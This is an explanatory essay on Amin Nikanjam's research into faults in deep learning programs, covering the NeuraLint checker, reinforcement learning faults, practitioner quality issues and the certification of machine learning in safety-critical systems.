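# Amin Nikanjam's view of software engineering as a route to dependable AI

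## Machine learning programs as software

Amin Nikanjam is a software engineering researcher who studies what goes wrong in programs that learn from data, and how developers can find and repair it. His field, software engineering for machine learning, tries to adapt methods developed for ordinary programs, such as testing and code review, to machine learning software systems. These are systems with at least one component that is a model learned from data, such as speech recognisers, recommendation systems and self-driving cars. Nikanjam holds that these systems are still software, and that engineers should check the program that trains a model as they would any other, because someone wrote it and it can be wrong. The strength of this position depends on how much of a learned system such checking can cover.

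Nikanjam worked on evolutionary algorithms and software verification before he turned to machine learning programs. He took his master's degree and doctorate at Iran University of Science and Technology, where, according to his homepage, he mainly investigated evolutionary algorithms, which search for a good solution by varying and selecting candidates over many generations. He later became an assistant professor at K. N. Toosi University of Technology in Tehran and began working on software verification. His publication list includes several joint papers from 2015 to 2019 on finding deadlocks and safety violations in systems described with graph transformations, a formal language in which a graph represents the state of a system and rewriting rules represent the ways that state can change. He was then an invited researcher at the University of Montréal and later a research associate at Polytechnique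 Montréal. The FSE 2024 conference site listed him at Polytechnique, and MSR 2026's *Amin Nikanjam* page lists him at Huawei Canada, where he is now a researcher.

### What counts as evidence of his view

The best evidence of Nikanjam's own views is a short article he wrote for IVADO, the Institute for Data Valorisation in Montréal. It is part of a series in which researchers describe a project in 800 words, and a science communication adviser guided him. The article is undated, but it reports results that he and his co-authors published in 2021, and he signed it as a research associate at Polytechnique, so he probably wrote it between then and his move to Huawei.

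Nikanjam also says on his homepage that he wants techniques and tools that improve the dependability, certifiability, reproducibility, maintainability and explainability of software built with AI. These goals agree with the article but add certification, which he does not mention there. He lists the goals without arguing for them.

No interview with Nikanjam or recording of his talks seems to be public. SEMLA, a meeting on software engineering and machine learning, scheduled a talk by him for October 30, 2022, on testing programs for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. The programme links to slides but not a video.

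Everything else is joint work. In January 2026, his page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed 37 journal papers and 22 conference papers, all with co-authors, and his name has not come first on any since 2022. A finding in one of these papers belongs to all its authors. It shows Nikanjam's own view only to the extent that signing a paper implies agreement with it, and his agreement presumably means more for some papers than for others. He and Houssem Ben Braiek contributed equally to the 2021 paper on NeuraLint, a tool that checks deep learning programs for faults, but he is the third of five authors on a 2025 study of fine-tuning language models and one of nearly a hundred on a 2024 safety benchmark.

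### The argument of the IVADO article

Nikanjam begins by claiming that a machine learning program, like any software, can be faulty, and that the results can be catastrophic. In the rest of the article, he argues from that claim to the recommendation that developers should have better tools.

Learning systems are programs that people write. *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2021) describes a deep learning program as code that specifies a neural network's structure and how the network learns from its training data. Foutse Khomh of Polytechnique Montréal, a frequent co-author of Nikanjam's, made the same point in a recorded talk. Khomh (2022) explained that before there is a model, a developer has to write code to fetch the data, automate the learning, and test and validate the result.

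Nikanjam separates two kinds of mistakes in machine learning programs. A fault is an error that can make a program crash or behave incorrectly. A design issue, or design smell, is a poor choice in a model's structure that lowers performance without making the program incorrect. In the article, he reports that his team identified 14 faults and 8 design issues for feedforward networks, in which information flows one way from input to output, by reviewing the literature and inspecting problematic programs by hand. Because the team inspected programs with known problems, the catalogue is good evidence of which mistakes occur but not of how common they are. The design issues are also more open to dispute than the faults. When the team surveyed 81 developers, between 47% and 68% agreed, depending on the issue, that it reflected a real problem.

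Nikanjam and his co-authors' opening example, a small program from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, shows the difference between a bug and poor design. The program sorts pictures of oranges from apples, and its accuracy was low. The last layer of its network applies softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. Its loss function, which measures the error that training is meant to reduce, is binary cross-entropy. Nikanjam and colleagues hold that softmax should be used with categorical cross-entropy instead, and they class the mismatch as a bug. They class two other choices as poor design. The number of filters, which detect patterns, falls from 224 to 55 to 13 through the layers, when it should normally grow, and the window each filter covers shrinks from 11 by 11 to 5 by 5 to 3 by 3.

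A failure is user-visible behavior that violates the running system's requirements. If a classifier is required to label 95 of 100 pictures correctly and manages only 70, it has failed. A single misjudged apple is not a failure, since nobody expects a learned model to be right every time. A program can also contain a fault that causes no failure, such as the mismatch in the fruit classifier. With exactly two classes, a network that gives the right fruit probability *p* must give the wrong one 1 − *p*, and both loss formulas equal −log *p*. The mismatch therefore does not affect training, so the low accuracy has another source, perhaps the design or the pictures. If the developer adds a third fruit, the two formulas give different values.

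Other faults affect every run. If a developer gives a two-class network a single output *z* and applies softmax to it, the result is *e^z*/*e^z*, which equals 1 for every image. The program runs without an error message, but the network learns nothing.

Quality assurance means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements, before and after release. For the fruit classifier, this would include reading the code for mismatches like these, measuring accuracy on pictures the network has not seen, and monitoring accuracy once people use the classifier.

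Nikanjam moves from mistakes in programs to bad decisions by learning components, which he writes can make other systems malfunction and, in safety-critical systems, threaten human life. (He also counts large financial losses here, although the term usually means systems whose failure can cause death, injury, or severe damage to equipment or the environment.) The actual cases are in a joint paper, *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023). It mentions an automated vehicle that caused an eight-car crash and put two minors in hospital, more than 400 crashes involving automated vehicles that US regulators reported for the roughly ten months to May 2022, and an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that turned down women more often than men. The paper cites these as consequences of poor quality in general and does not trace any of them to a coding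 mistake. A hiring tool with flawless code can still learn to prefer men from biased records. The argument is loosest here, because the fact that faults degrade decisions does not show that they cause most of the bad decisions people worry about.

NeuraLint found 70.5% of the known problems in its test programs and raised no false alarms. Nikanjam takes this as evidence that systematic techniques can find mistakes in machine learning programs. He concludes that development teams should have such techniques, especially developers who are not machine learning experts.

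The reason for that emphasis is clearer in the NeuraLint paper. Libraries such as Keras and TensorFlow let a newcomer assemble a network in a few lines by filling in default settings and hiding the algebra. But some of what a library hides works properly only if the developer meets certain conditions. PyTorch, for example, leaves it to the developer to clear the gradients (the quantities that tell training which way to adjust the weights) after each training step, and a developer who does not know this gets a program that runs but trains badly. An automatic check is a reasonable remedy for this kind of missing knowledge, but not for every quality problem. Côté and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners about such problems, attribute most of them to poor tooling, limited knowledge or organisational difficulties, and a fault checker does little about the last of these.

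Nikanjam concludes only that quality assurance is necessary. In the article, he neither states nor implies that a program without faults makes a safe system.

He also proposes organising the checking with a quality profile, a set of quality measurements and indicators that determine when a team must raise a quality issue and deal with it, throughout the system's life. He does not specify the measurements or thresholds. For the fruit classifier, one measurement might be accuracy on last week's pictures, with a drop below 95% as the signal to investigate. The idea matters because the team keeps measuring quality after release instead of only judging it beforehand.

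### How far "like any software" holds

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software. A payroll program, for example, deducts a certain tax above a certain salary because a programmer typed that condition, and if the deduction is wrong, a line of code is wrong. In machine learning, people write a procedure that derives the rules from data. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021), a literature review, Tambon, Laberge, Nikanjam and seven colleagues describe this as a shift from deductive to inductive construction, and regard it as the basic reason machine learning could not meet the existing safety rules for critical systems.

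Correct code can therefore produce a bad model. Suppose the fruit classifier's code has no faults, but every apple in the training pictures lies on a white table. The network may well learn to recognise white tables instead of apples, and would then call an orange on a white table an apple. Reviewing the code would not reveal the problem. Tambon and colleagues say, roughly, that an algorithm can work as it was trained to but not as its makers intended.

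According to *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), from another research group, a conventional program fails at a line that someone can point to. In a trained network, the cause is spread across many weights, so a debugger has no single place to stop. In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, which Nikanjam co-wrote, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) name randomness as one reason deep learning systems behave differently from traditional ones. Training usually starts from random weights, so the same code can produce a different model on each run, and a test that passes today may fail tomorrow even if nobody edits the code. Khomh said that these programs fail as all programs do but in a wider range of ways, and that the learning rate alone (how far training moves the weights at each step) can separate an excellent model from a very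 poor one.

These points narrow Nikanjam's premise but don't refute it. "Machine learning program" can mean the training code or the trained model. The code is "like any software" because people wrote it, other people can read it, and its lines can be right or wrong. The model is like other software only in the loose sense that it runs on a computer and can go wrong. The article starts with the code but ends with decisions, which come from the model.

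Nikanjam's co-authored work contains a reply. Engineers check software against a specification, a statement of what the system must do. Tambon and colleagues argue that when the rules come from data, the specification must cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. For the fruit classifier, it might require that apples appear against many backgrounds, and engineers could then check for violations such as the white table. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), an independent paper, treats the sample data as a second, "inductive" requirements specification and measures its quality by how much of the written specification it covers. If the written requirements for a car include driving at night and the data contain no night scenes, the gap in coverage can be measured.

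The reply seems right but incomplete. It keeps the most useful part of engineering practice, comparing a thing with a prior statement of what it should be, but someone has to write that statement. An engineer can measure coverage only against requirements that somebody thought of, and few people would think to write "ignore the table" before seeing a model fail to do so. Developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot spell out the rules for a task. Even familiar qualities can be hard to measure. Côté and colleagues, citing earlier research on requirements, ask how one would measure the maintainability of a machine learning system at all.

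The early tools also covered only part of the enlarged specification. Nikanjam and colleagues built NeuraLint on static analysis, which checks a program's code without running it. They excluded faults in the data and left settings such as the learning rate to be judged by experiment, because the code does not contain the information needed to assess either.

The extensions Nikanjam lists at the end of the IVADO article would partly close that gap. Two of them would broaden the same kind of check by adding more rules and covering other architectures, such as recurrent networks, which process sequences. He does not mention transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. He names reinforcement learning as another application, and he had already co-written a 2021 preprint on faults in reinforcement learning programs.

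The remaining items address problems that the code alone cannot show. Dynamic analysis involves running a program and observing its behavior, so a checker can see how the network handles its data; Khomh gave the same reason for adding it to static checks. Nikanjam would also extend the quality profile to performance that decays over time. Unlike ordinary code, which keeps behaving the same way if it is left unchanged on the same machine, a model can get worse without anyone changing it, because its inputs come to differ from the data it learned from. Côté and colleagues conclude that teams have to keep assessing a model's accuracy and robustness in production. Nikanjam's last extension covers quality problems that arise when a learned component interacts with other parts of the system, which can happen even if each part meets its requirements when checked separately.

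## Finding faults in deep learning programs

NeuraLint checks the code of a deep learning program against 23 rules for building and training neural networks. It doesn't run the program, so it needs no training data and finishes in seconds.

### How NeuraLint works

NeuraLint first parses the program into a syntax tree, an outline of its statements and how they nest. It then goes through the program line by line, tracks the values of variables, and picks out the calls to TensorFlow or Keras that add a layer, set the loss function or configure the training. It uses these calls to build a graph with three main parts. The architecture is the chain of layers from input to output. The learner contains the loss function, settings such as the batch size, and the optimiser, which adjusts the weights. The data part contains the labels and other information about the dataset. NeuraLint also computes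 the shape of the array of numbers that each layer receives, because developers usually leave this to the library.

Nikanjam and colleagues wrote each rule as one or more graph transformations. A graph transformation searches a graph for a pattern and changes the graph wherever the pattern occurs. For example, one rule forbids two activation functions, the nonlinear steps after a layer's weighted sums, in a row. Its transformation searches for a layer with trainable weights followed by two activations, with no other trainable layer in between, and attaches a fault code to the layer. GROOVE, an existing tool for graph transformation, applies the rules until no pattern matches. NeuraLint then collects the fault codes into a report for the developer. The whole process took about two seconds per program in the team's tests.

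The rules fall into four groups.

| Group | Rules | Example | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect model parameter or structure | 5 | The initial weights must not all be equal | The neurons in a layer compute the same value and receive the same corrections, so they never come to differ |
| Unaligned tensor (an array with the wrong shape) | 4 | A layer that reshapes data must keep the total number of elements | The program usually crashes |
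| API misuse (wrong use of a library's functions) | 5 | The loss function must suit the output of the last layer | The program may apply the last activation twice, because some loss functions already include it |
| Structure inefficiency | 9 | Dropout, which blanks out random units during training, belongs after max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window | Pooling discards many of the blanked-out units anyway, so dropout has little effect |

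The first three groups contain the 14 faults that Nikanjam counts in the IVADO article. The last group contains his eight design issues and one more rule, that layers should narrow gradually.

### Broken rules and failing programs

Only some rule violations harm a program. Applying softmax to a single output does, because the result is always 1, so the gradient is zero and training never changes the weights. This happens with any data, so NeuraLint can detect it from the code alone. In one of the real programs in the evaluation, NeuraLint correctly flagged the last layer, where the accepted answer on Stack Overflow was to replace softmax with sigmoid, which turns a single score into a probability.

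The paper's opening example, the classifier for oranges and apples, breaks a rule harmlessly, since with two classes its loss function gives the same value as the recommended one. If the correct fruit gets a probability of 0.8, both losses are −ln 0.8, or 0.223. (This calculation and the next are not in the paper.)

With a third fruit and outputs of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the losses differ. Categorical cross-entropy depends only on the output for the correct class, so it is still 0.223. Binary cross-entropy treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question and averages the results, giving (0.223 + 0.105 + 0.105)/3, or 0.145. The network can still learn, because both losses are lowest when the correct class gets a probability of 1.

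The Stack Overflow answers to the original question are consistent with this. In their evaluation, Nikanjam and colleagues list the two fixes that users recommended for this program, a smaller network and a different optimiser. Neither changes the loss function, though the real cause of the low accuracy is unknown because nobody had accepted an answer.

The rules about structure are even less reliable as tests of failure, because they rest on convention. NeuraLint also flags the fruit classifier for its shrinking windows. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image recognition competition in 2012, has windows that shrink in the same sequence, from 11 by 11 to 5 by 5 to 3 by 3. Later networks did better with small windows throughout, so the advice is reasonable, but breaking the rule is weak evidence of a fault.

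Developers are divided about these rules too. In *Design Smells in Deep Learning Programs*, Nikanjam and Khomh (2021) identified the design issues partly from 659 programs that performed poorly. For their survey, they emailed about 3,600 contributors to relevant GitHub projects and also recruited through Reddit and personal contacts. Of the 81 who replied, 61 had three years of experience or less.

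Respondents agreed most often (68%) with the rule that batch normalisation (rescaling a layer's values using statistics from the current batch of examples) should come before dropout. They agreed least often (47%) with the rule that a layer should have no bias term if batch normalisation follows it. Several called the extra bias redundant but harmless, which seems right, since batch normalisation cancels it. On the rule about window sizes, 49% agreed and 27% disagreed. Many respondents objected that the best design depends on the data and the task, and that developers should find it by trying different settings. Nikanjam and Khomh replied that a list of known bad practices still saves time and computing power during that search.

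Their reply is fair, and 86% of respondents said they would use a tool that detects these issues. But the survey measures opinion, and finding out whether a design issue lowers accuracy requires training the network with and without it. Nikanjam and Khomh cite such experiments for some of the eight issues but did not run any themselves. A warning about structure is therefore a reason for a developer to try an alternative.

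### The authors' evaluation

Nikanjam and colleagues tested NeuraLint on 28 synthetic programs and 34 real ones. They made the synthetic programs by planting faults in two well-known image classifiers, and NeuraLint found every fault. They acknowledge that this test served mainly to debug the tool. The real programs came from Stack Overflow and GitHub and had 44 known problems, of which NeuraLint found 31, a recall of 70.5%. It also reported 33 problems that no user or earlier study had mentioned, 29 of them design issues.

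NeuraLint produced no false positives in the evaluation, but for the 33 new reports this was the judgement of two of the authors, who checked the programs and NeuraLint's output by hand. The paper attributes the perfect precision to the fact that NeuraLint reports violations of its own rules. The figure therefore shows that the programs broke those rules, but not how many of the violations did any damage. Because all the programs had known problems, the evaluation also does not show how often NeuraLint would interrupt a developer whose program works well. The AlexNet example suggests that it sometimes would.

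The recall also applies only to the kinds of fault that NeuraLint covers, because the authors removed programs with other kinds before the test. To estimate how much this leaves out, they used a taxonomy of real deep learning faults that Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues published in 2020. The categories that NeuraLint addresses contain 51.7% of the faults in the taxonomy, and more than half of these are arrays with the wrong shape. If NeuraLint found 70.5% of the faults in those categories and none outside them, it would find about 36% of all the faults in the taxonomy.

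NeuraLint did worse on the GitHub programs, where it found 5 of 10 known problems. More advanced developers had written these programs, often with unusual designs that the tool's rules did not cover. Other misses came from the limits of static analysis. One program, for example, crashed because of the size of the data it loaded, which is known only when the program runs. NeuraLint was also built for TensorFlow 1.15 and fails to recognise some components in programs for other versions, because the library's functions changed between releases. Someone would have to keep updating the tool as the libraries change.

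### An independent test

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, compared NeuraLint with three other fault-finding tools and with GPT-4, a general-purpose language model. They used 22 faulty models, 13 from a collection of working models with one planted fault each and nine that they reproduced from Stack Overflow questions. They kept only faults whose repair measurably improved the model, so breaking a rule was not enough to count as a fault.

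A faulty model often has more than one good repair. For example, either a higher learning rate or more training may fix a network that learns too slowly. Kim and colleagues therefore searched for alternative fixes by changing one setting after another and training each variant ten times. They kept the variants that performed at least as well as the original fix. They scored each tool twice, first against the original fix and then against whichever fix was closest to the tool's report.

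| Tool | Method | Recall, original fix only | Recall, with alternative fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuraLint | Rules applied to the code | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| DeepFD | Classifiers that learned from the training runs of faulty models | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| UMLAUT | Rules applied to the code and the training run | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | Rules applied to the training run | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | Language model that reads the code | 0.84 | 0.91 |

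NeuraLint's recall is much lower here than in its original evaluation, partly because the faults are different. None of the 37 faults in the 22 models is a shape error, and 15 are a wrong learning rate, batch size or number of training passes, which NeuraLint cannot judge from the code. Kim and colleagues excluded faults that crash a program when they chose which repairs to study, whereas 16 of the 34 real programs in NeuraLint's original evaluation crashed. NeuraLint also could not process three of the models and scored zero on them.

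Scope explains only part of the gap. Sixteen of the faults involve activation functions, initial weights or loss functions, all of which the rules address, yet NeuraLint identified only seven of them. In four other cases it reported a loss function fault when the recorded fault was in an activation function. These were probably near misses, because NeuraLint checks whether the last activation and the loss function are compatible, and the code does not show which of the two the developer got wrong. Its score rose in all four cases once alternative fixes counted.

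GPT-4 did far better, although its training data may have helped. The nine real faults come from public Stack Overflow posts that may have been in that data, as Kim and colleagues point out. The planted faults cannot have been, but the models that contain them handle standard exercises, such as recognising handwritten digits or sorting news stories, so GPT-4 may have detected departures from the usual solutions. It found every planted fault, but its recall on the real ones was 0.62, measured against the original fixes. In a separate test of repair, GPT-4's changes left the news classifier with an accuracy of 0.81, whichever of seven faults it had started with. One would expect this if GPT-4 was suggesting a good standard configuration each time instead of diagnosing the fault. Such suggestions still help a developer with an ordinary task, but perhaps less so one with an unusual design.

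GPT-4 also gave six or seven suggestions per program on average, which makes high recall easier. That cannot account for its lead, however, because its precision against the original fixes was higher too, at 0.39 compared with 0.23 for NeuraLint. NeuraLint's remaining advantages are that it names the rule behind each warning and gives the same report every time, whereas GPT-4's answers varied from run to run.

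Language models have become much better at programming since GPT-4 was released in 2023, so a developer whose network trains badly would now probably do better to ask one than to run NeuraLint. This is evidence against handwritten rules as the best way to find such faults, but not against Nikanjam's broader claim that developers need help finding them.

### Faults in reinforcement learning programs

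A reinforcement learning program trains an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards. The developer therefore has to write code that advances the environment, detects when an attempt has ended, and makes the agent try unfamiliar actions. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues searched 761 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues for mistakes in this code. They found 27 clear examples, which they sorted into 11 types.

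In one program for CartPole, for example, a standard exercise in which an agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, the agent always took the action that its network currently rated highest. It had little chance to discover better actions, so its reward stopped improving. The remedy was to make the agent act at random some of the time, especially early in training. In a survey of 19 developers and researchers, 89% had come across this type of fault, and 63% considered it both serious and hard to fix.

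The same team built DRLinter, which applies NeuraLint's method to these faults. It found the planted fault in all 15 synthetic programs and 75% of the known faults in six real ones, with no false positives. Six programs are too few for a reliable estimate. DRLinter works only on programs that use the deep Q-network, an algorithm in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action. Among the faults it missed was an unsuitable activation function, because its graph leaves out the network's internal structure. NeuraLint's rules cover activation functions, so a developer would need both kinds of check.

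The randomness of training also makes it hard to find these faults by running the program. One survey respondent complained that performance can vary greatly with the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon and colleagues studied how to tell whether a test can reveal a fault despite this randomness. Mutation testing means planting faults in a program and checking whether the tests detect them. Here each test is a version of the environment, such as CartPole with a heavier pole. An earlier method compared the average reward of one healthy agent with that of one faulty agent, so the result could depend on which two agents the tester trained. Tambon and colleagues also considered statistical definitions of detection, which compare a group of healthy agents with a group of faulty ones.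 They found that the choice of definition can change whether a planted fault counts as detected, so a claim that a set of tests catches most faults means little unless it states the definition used.

They based their planted faults on existing catalogues of real mistakes, because tests that catch unrealistic faults may miss the ones developers make. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) took the same approach but first compiled a new catalogue of reinforcement learning faults from software repositories.

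### Faults in the libraries

NeuraLint and DRLinter check a developer's code, but Keras and TensorFlow can have faults of their own. Some are silent bugs, which produce wrong results without a crash or an error message. In *Publications*, Nikanjam lists *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, a 2024 journal article he wrote with Florian Tambon and three others.

Suppose a library function restores some of a saved model's weights incorrectly when reloading it. A program that calls the function properly breaks none of NeuraLint's rules. The developer sees only that the model has become less accurate, and will probably look for the mistake in the program or the data. Running the model on the same pictures before saving and after reloading would reveal the problem, because the answers should be identical.

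## Quality and certification in safety-critical systems

A fault checker examines one program, but the model that program trains has to work in a larger system with outside data, other software and users. Côté and colleagues asked people who build such systems what goes wrong.

### What practitioners report

Côté and colleagues interviewed 42 people between July 2022 and February 2023. Fourteen worked at MoovAI, a Montréal company that develops quality assurance for machine learning and helped fund the study. They found most of the others through GitHub. They dropped six interviews because of a language barrier or a lack of relevant experience. That leaves 36, the number used in the study's demographic figures, so the 37 in the abstract appears to be a slip. In their published plan, they aimed for at least 50 interviews, but they stopped when the interviews no longer produced anything new.

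The interviews yielded 18 recurring quality issues. Four concern evaluating models and data, two concern explaining predictions, and three each concern debugging, efficiency, maintenance and reliability. Few are coding mistakes of the kind NeuraLint checks for. One interviewee's recommendation system relied on data that another process replaced every day, so the data that had triggered a bug was often gone by the time she heard of the bug. Another bought weather data from a supplier that corrected old readings without notice, so the model had learned from values that no longer existed. When Covid-19 changed people's behaviour, some teams could not retrain their models because they had too little data from the new conditions.

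To find out how common the issues are, Côté and colleagues asked other practitioners to rate each one from 1 (never experienced) to 5 (frequent). They kept the 21 answers from people with at least three years' experience. These five issues had the largest share of ratings of 4 or 5.

| Issue | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Judging the quality of a dataset | 10 of 12 |
| Keeping a model reliable when outsiders supply the data | 14 of 21 |
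| Defining a measure of whether the system achieves its purpose | 13 of 20 |
| Simulating the environment in which the model will work | 12 of 19 |
| Debugging when other teams manage the data | 12 of 20 |

The order of these issues means little, because nine of the 21 respondents skipped the question about datasets and one or two different answers would rearrange the rest. The gap between these issues and the least common ones is more convincing, since only about a fifth of respondents often had trouble with slow responses or with a model's use of memory.

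The interviewees also described 21 coping strategies, such as saving a copy of every record a model uses, or going back to an earlier model when new training data turns out to be bad. Côté and colleagues present these as ways to soften the consequences, but did not measure how well any of them works. The interviewees had no strategy for four of the five issues in the table. For the fifth, unreliable outside data, some teams buy the same information from two suppliers and compare the results.

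Missing tools, organisational problems and limited knowledge, the three main causes that Côté and colleagues identify, call for different remedies. One interviewee had tried several tools for checking data and found it less work to throw suspicious records away, a problem that better tools could solve. Tools help less when the error is in another team's data and that team has more urgent work. On limited knowledge, one interviewee said that junior colleagues trust test-set accuracy too much and then release models that perform poorly.

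Interviewees often dealt with unreliable test results by releasing the model and measuring what happened. One said she should have started comparing versions on live users sooner, instead of improving her simulation. That is sensible for an online shop, but an aircraft manufacturer can't test whether a collision-avoidance system works with passengers on board. It needs evidence beforehand that convinces someone outside the company. The interviews provide little information about this situation, since 78% of the interviewees worked for information technology companies and the other sectors listed do not include aviation or car-making.

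### What certification adds

In their review of certification research, Tambon and colleagues use a standard definition of certification, in which an outside body confirms in writing that a product, process or service meets stated requirements.

Suppose a company builds a landing aid that finds the runway in camera images. Testing means running the aid on images whose correct answer is known and counting its mistakes. Quality assurance includes testing and the company's other checks, such as reviewing the training images and monitoring the aid in service. For certification, an aviation authority examines the company's evidence and states in writing that the aid meets the authority's requirements. Unlike testing, certification requires an agreed standard that defines the requirements and what counts as evidence.

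For ordinary software, standards set the requirements for quality and certification. DO-178C covers software on aircraft, and ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Both standards are stricter where a failure would do more harm.

### Why the older standards fit learned components badly

For the most critical software, DO-178C requires a form of code coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an aircraft may reverse its engines' thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. If the programmer forgot to check the wheels, one of these tests fails. The method works because each condition in the code corresponds to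 something the designers wanted.

The code that runs a neural network contains almost no conditional branches. It does the same multiplications and additions for every image. Where it does branch, for instance to replace negative numbers with zero, a single image usually triggers both paths many times. One picture of a runway can therefore exercise every branch, even if the network misclassifies the runway as a road. Code coverage does not measure the network's weights, which contain what it learned.

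Researchers have tried to adapt the idea to neural networks through neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates beyond some threshold. Tambon and colleagues report the main criticism, that testers can easily reach high coverage without showing that the network is resilient, because the measure doesn't account for how neurons work together or how strongly each one responds. Later versions, including one modelled on the DO-178C criterion, address some of these problems, but they still measure activity inside the network, which doesn't establish that its outputs are correct.

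Traceability is a difficulty as well as coverage. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019, and its first task was to work out why the existing standards could not be relied on. The analysis is in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and the committee summarised it for American regulators in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In conventional development, people design software for other people to read and can trace each piece of source code to a requirement, but they cannot do this for an individual weight.

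### The certification review

Tambon and colleagues looked for alternatives in the research literature. They worked within DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a project that joins a research institute in Toulouse with IVADO and an aerospace research consortium in Québec. Its Canadian industrial partners were the aerospace companies Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier. The team focused mainly on transport. They searched seven databases for papers published between January 2015 and September 2020 and narrowed the 13,464 results to 217.

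Nikanjam and his co-authors divide the question of how to certify a machine-learning system into three: what the requirements should be, how developers can meet them, and what a third party should do to confirm that they have. They sort the papers they reviewed into six areas, or pillars.

| Pillar | What it could contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Models whose answers hold up when inputs differ from the training data, by accident or by design | Many results come from experiments that nobody can yet fully explain |
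| Uncertainty | A warning that the model is unsure or the input unfamiliar, so that a backup can take over | Researchers tried the warnings on only a few kinds of unfamiliar input |
| Explainability | Reasons for a decision, which help engineers trace an error | No agreed way to tell whether an explanation gives the model's real reasons |
| Verification | Proofs and tests that expose violations of a requirement | Proofs become unmanageable for large networks, and most tests rest on rules of thumb |
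| Safe reinforcement learning | Limits that keep an agent from dangerous actions | Mostly toy problems and simple control tasks |
| Direct certification | A complete process, from requirements to approval | Few or no detailed case studies |

Only 14 papers belonged to the last pillar. Tambon and colleagues concluded that no certification method, as they defined it, yet existed for machine learning systems.

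Their complaints explain much of that result. Most experiments used MNIST, CIFAR or ImageNet, which contain handwritten digits or everyday images. Only about a fifth of the datasets involved driving or flying. A method that works on small images of digits may also work on images of runways, but a certification authority would want evidence that it does.

The second complaint is about weak links with industry, which has the realistic data, although about 32% of the papers already came from collaborations between universities and companies. Tambon and colleagues recommend more projects like DEEL, which funded their review. They also suggest that researchers first adapt methods to the needs of one industrial partner at a time, because a uniform standard is further off. This practical advice seems sound despite the funding connection.

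The most important complaint for certification is that researchers study the pillars separately, although a real system needs several at once and they can interfere with each other. In one study under review, inputs that were both unfamiliar and deliberately altered got past detectors for either problem. Training a network to resist deliberate alterations can also require a larger network, which is harder to explain.

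Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by certifying only a monitor, a simpler component that checks the network and switches to a conventional backup when something looks wrong. For the landing aid, the monitor might hand control to the pilot whenever the reported runway is far from its position on the map. Tambon and colleagues point out that this helps only if the monitor is easier to certify than the network. That is probably true of a monitor that compares positions with a map, but not of one that has to recognise every unfamiliar image, because recognising such images is one of the unsolved problems in the table.

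### Proofs about code and proofs about behaviour

A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence an engineer can offer. For ordinary code, such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Proofs now take far less work because language models can write much of a machine-checkable proof. Attempting a proof also often exposes bugs in the code.

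If proofs were easier to produce, they could remove a whole class of faults from the software around a learned component and from the code that runs it, but they would not show that the component behaves well. For example, a proof that the code for multiplying inputs by weights never reads the wrong part of memory holds for any weights, including those of the fruit classifier that learned to recognise white tables.

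Proofs about the weights are also possible, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. A network is robust around an input *x* if it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance *δ* of *x*. For example, a toy network with two inputs might answer "apple" when 3*a* − 2*b* is positive. At *a* = *b* = 1, the value is 1. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, the lowest value is 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 1.1 = 0.5, so the answer is always "apple". If each can vary by up to 0.3, the lowest value is 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 1.3 = −0.5, so "apple" is no longer guaranteed.

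Real networks are harder to check, partly because many of their neurons replace negative values with zero. Each such neuron has two cases, so 50 of them can have up to 2^50 combinations, or about a quadrillion. Tools such as Reluplex, which Tambon and colleagues describe, avoid checking most of these one by one. Given a region of inputs and a region of outputs, Reluplex either finds an input in the first that produces an output in the second or proves that there is none. Even so, the computing time can grow extremely fast with the size of the network.

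Somebody also has to state the property to be proved, an obstacle that a faster computer would not remove. Researchers often test these tools on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so an engineer can write down exactly which situations require a turn. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are pictures of apples, so proofs for images mostly cover small changes to particular pictures and do not cover a new picture taken in different light.

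Nikanjam also worked on formal methods for reinforcement learning. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross a six-by-six grid while an adversary learned to collide with it. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, collided, or had taken 100 steps. Without a defence, the agent collided in about 41% of episodes at the end of training.

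They tried three defences. Extra reward based on the distance to the goal cut collisions to 5%, and extra reward for cells with few past collisions cut them to 30%. The third made the agent reject its first-choice move if that move led into the adversary's cell. Collisions fell to almost zero, but the agent's average score was about −100 per episode, roughly what it would get for wandering until time ran out.

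Nouwou Mindom and colleagues then turned each trained agent into a table of probabilities for moving from cell to cell and analysed it with PRISM, a program that computes exact probabilities for such models. The agent had a 10% chance of reaching the goal within 100 steps with the distance reward, and zero chance with the other defences or no defence. They concluded that none of the four cases was safe.

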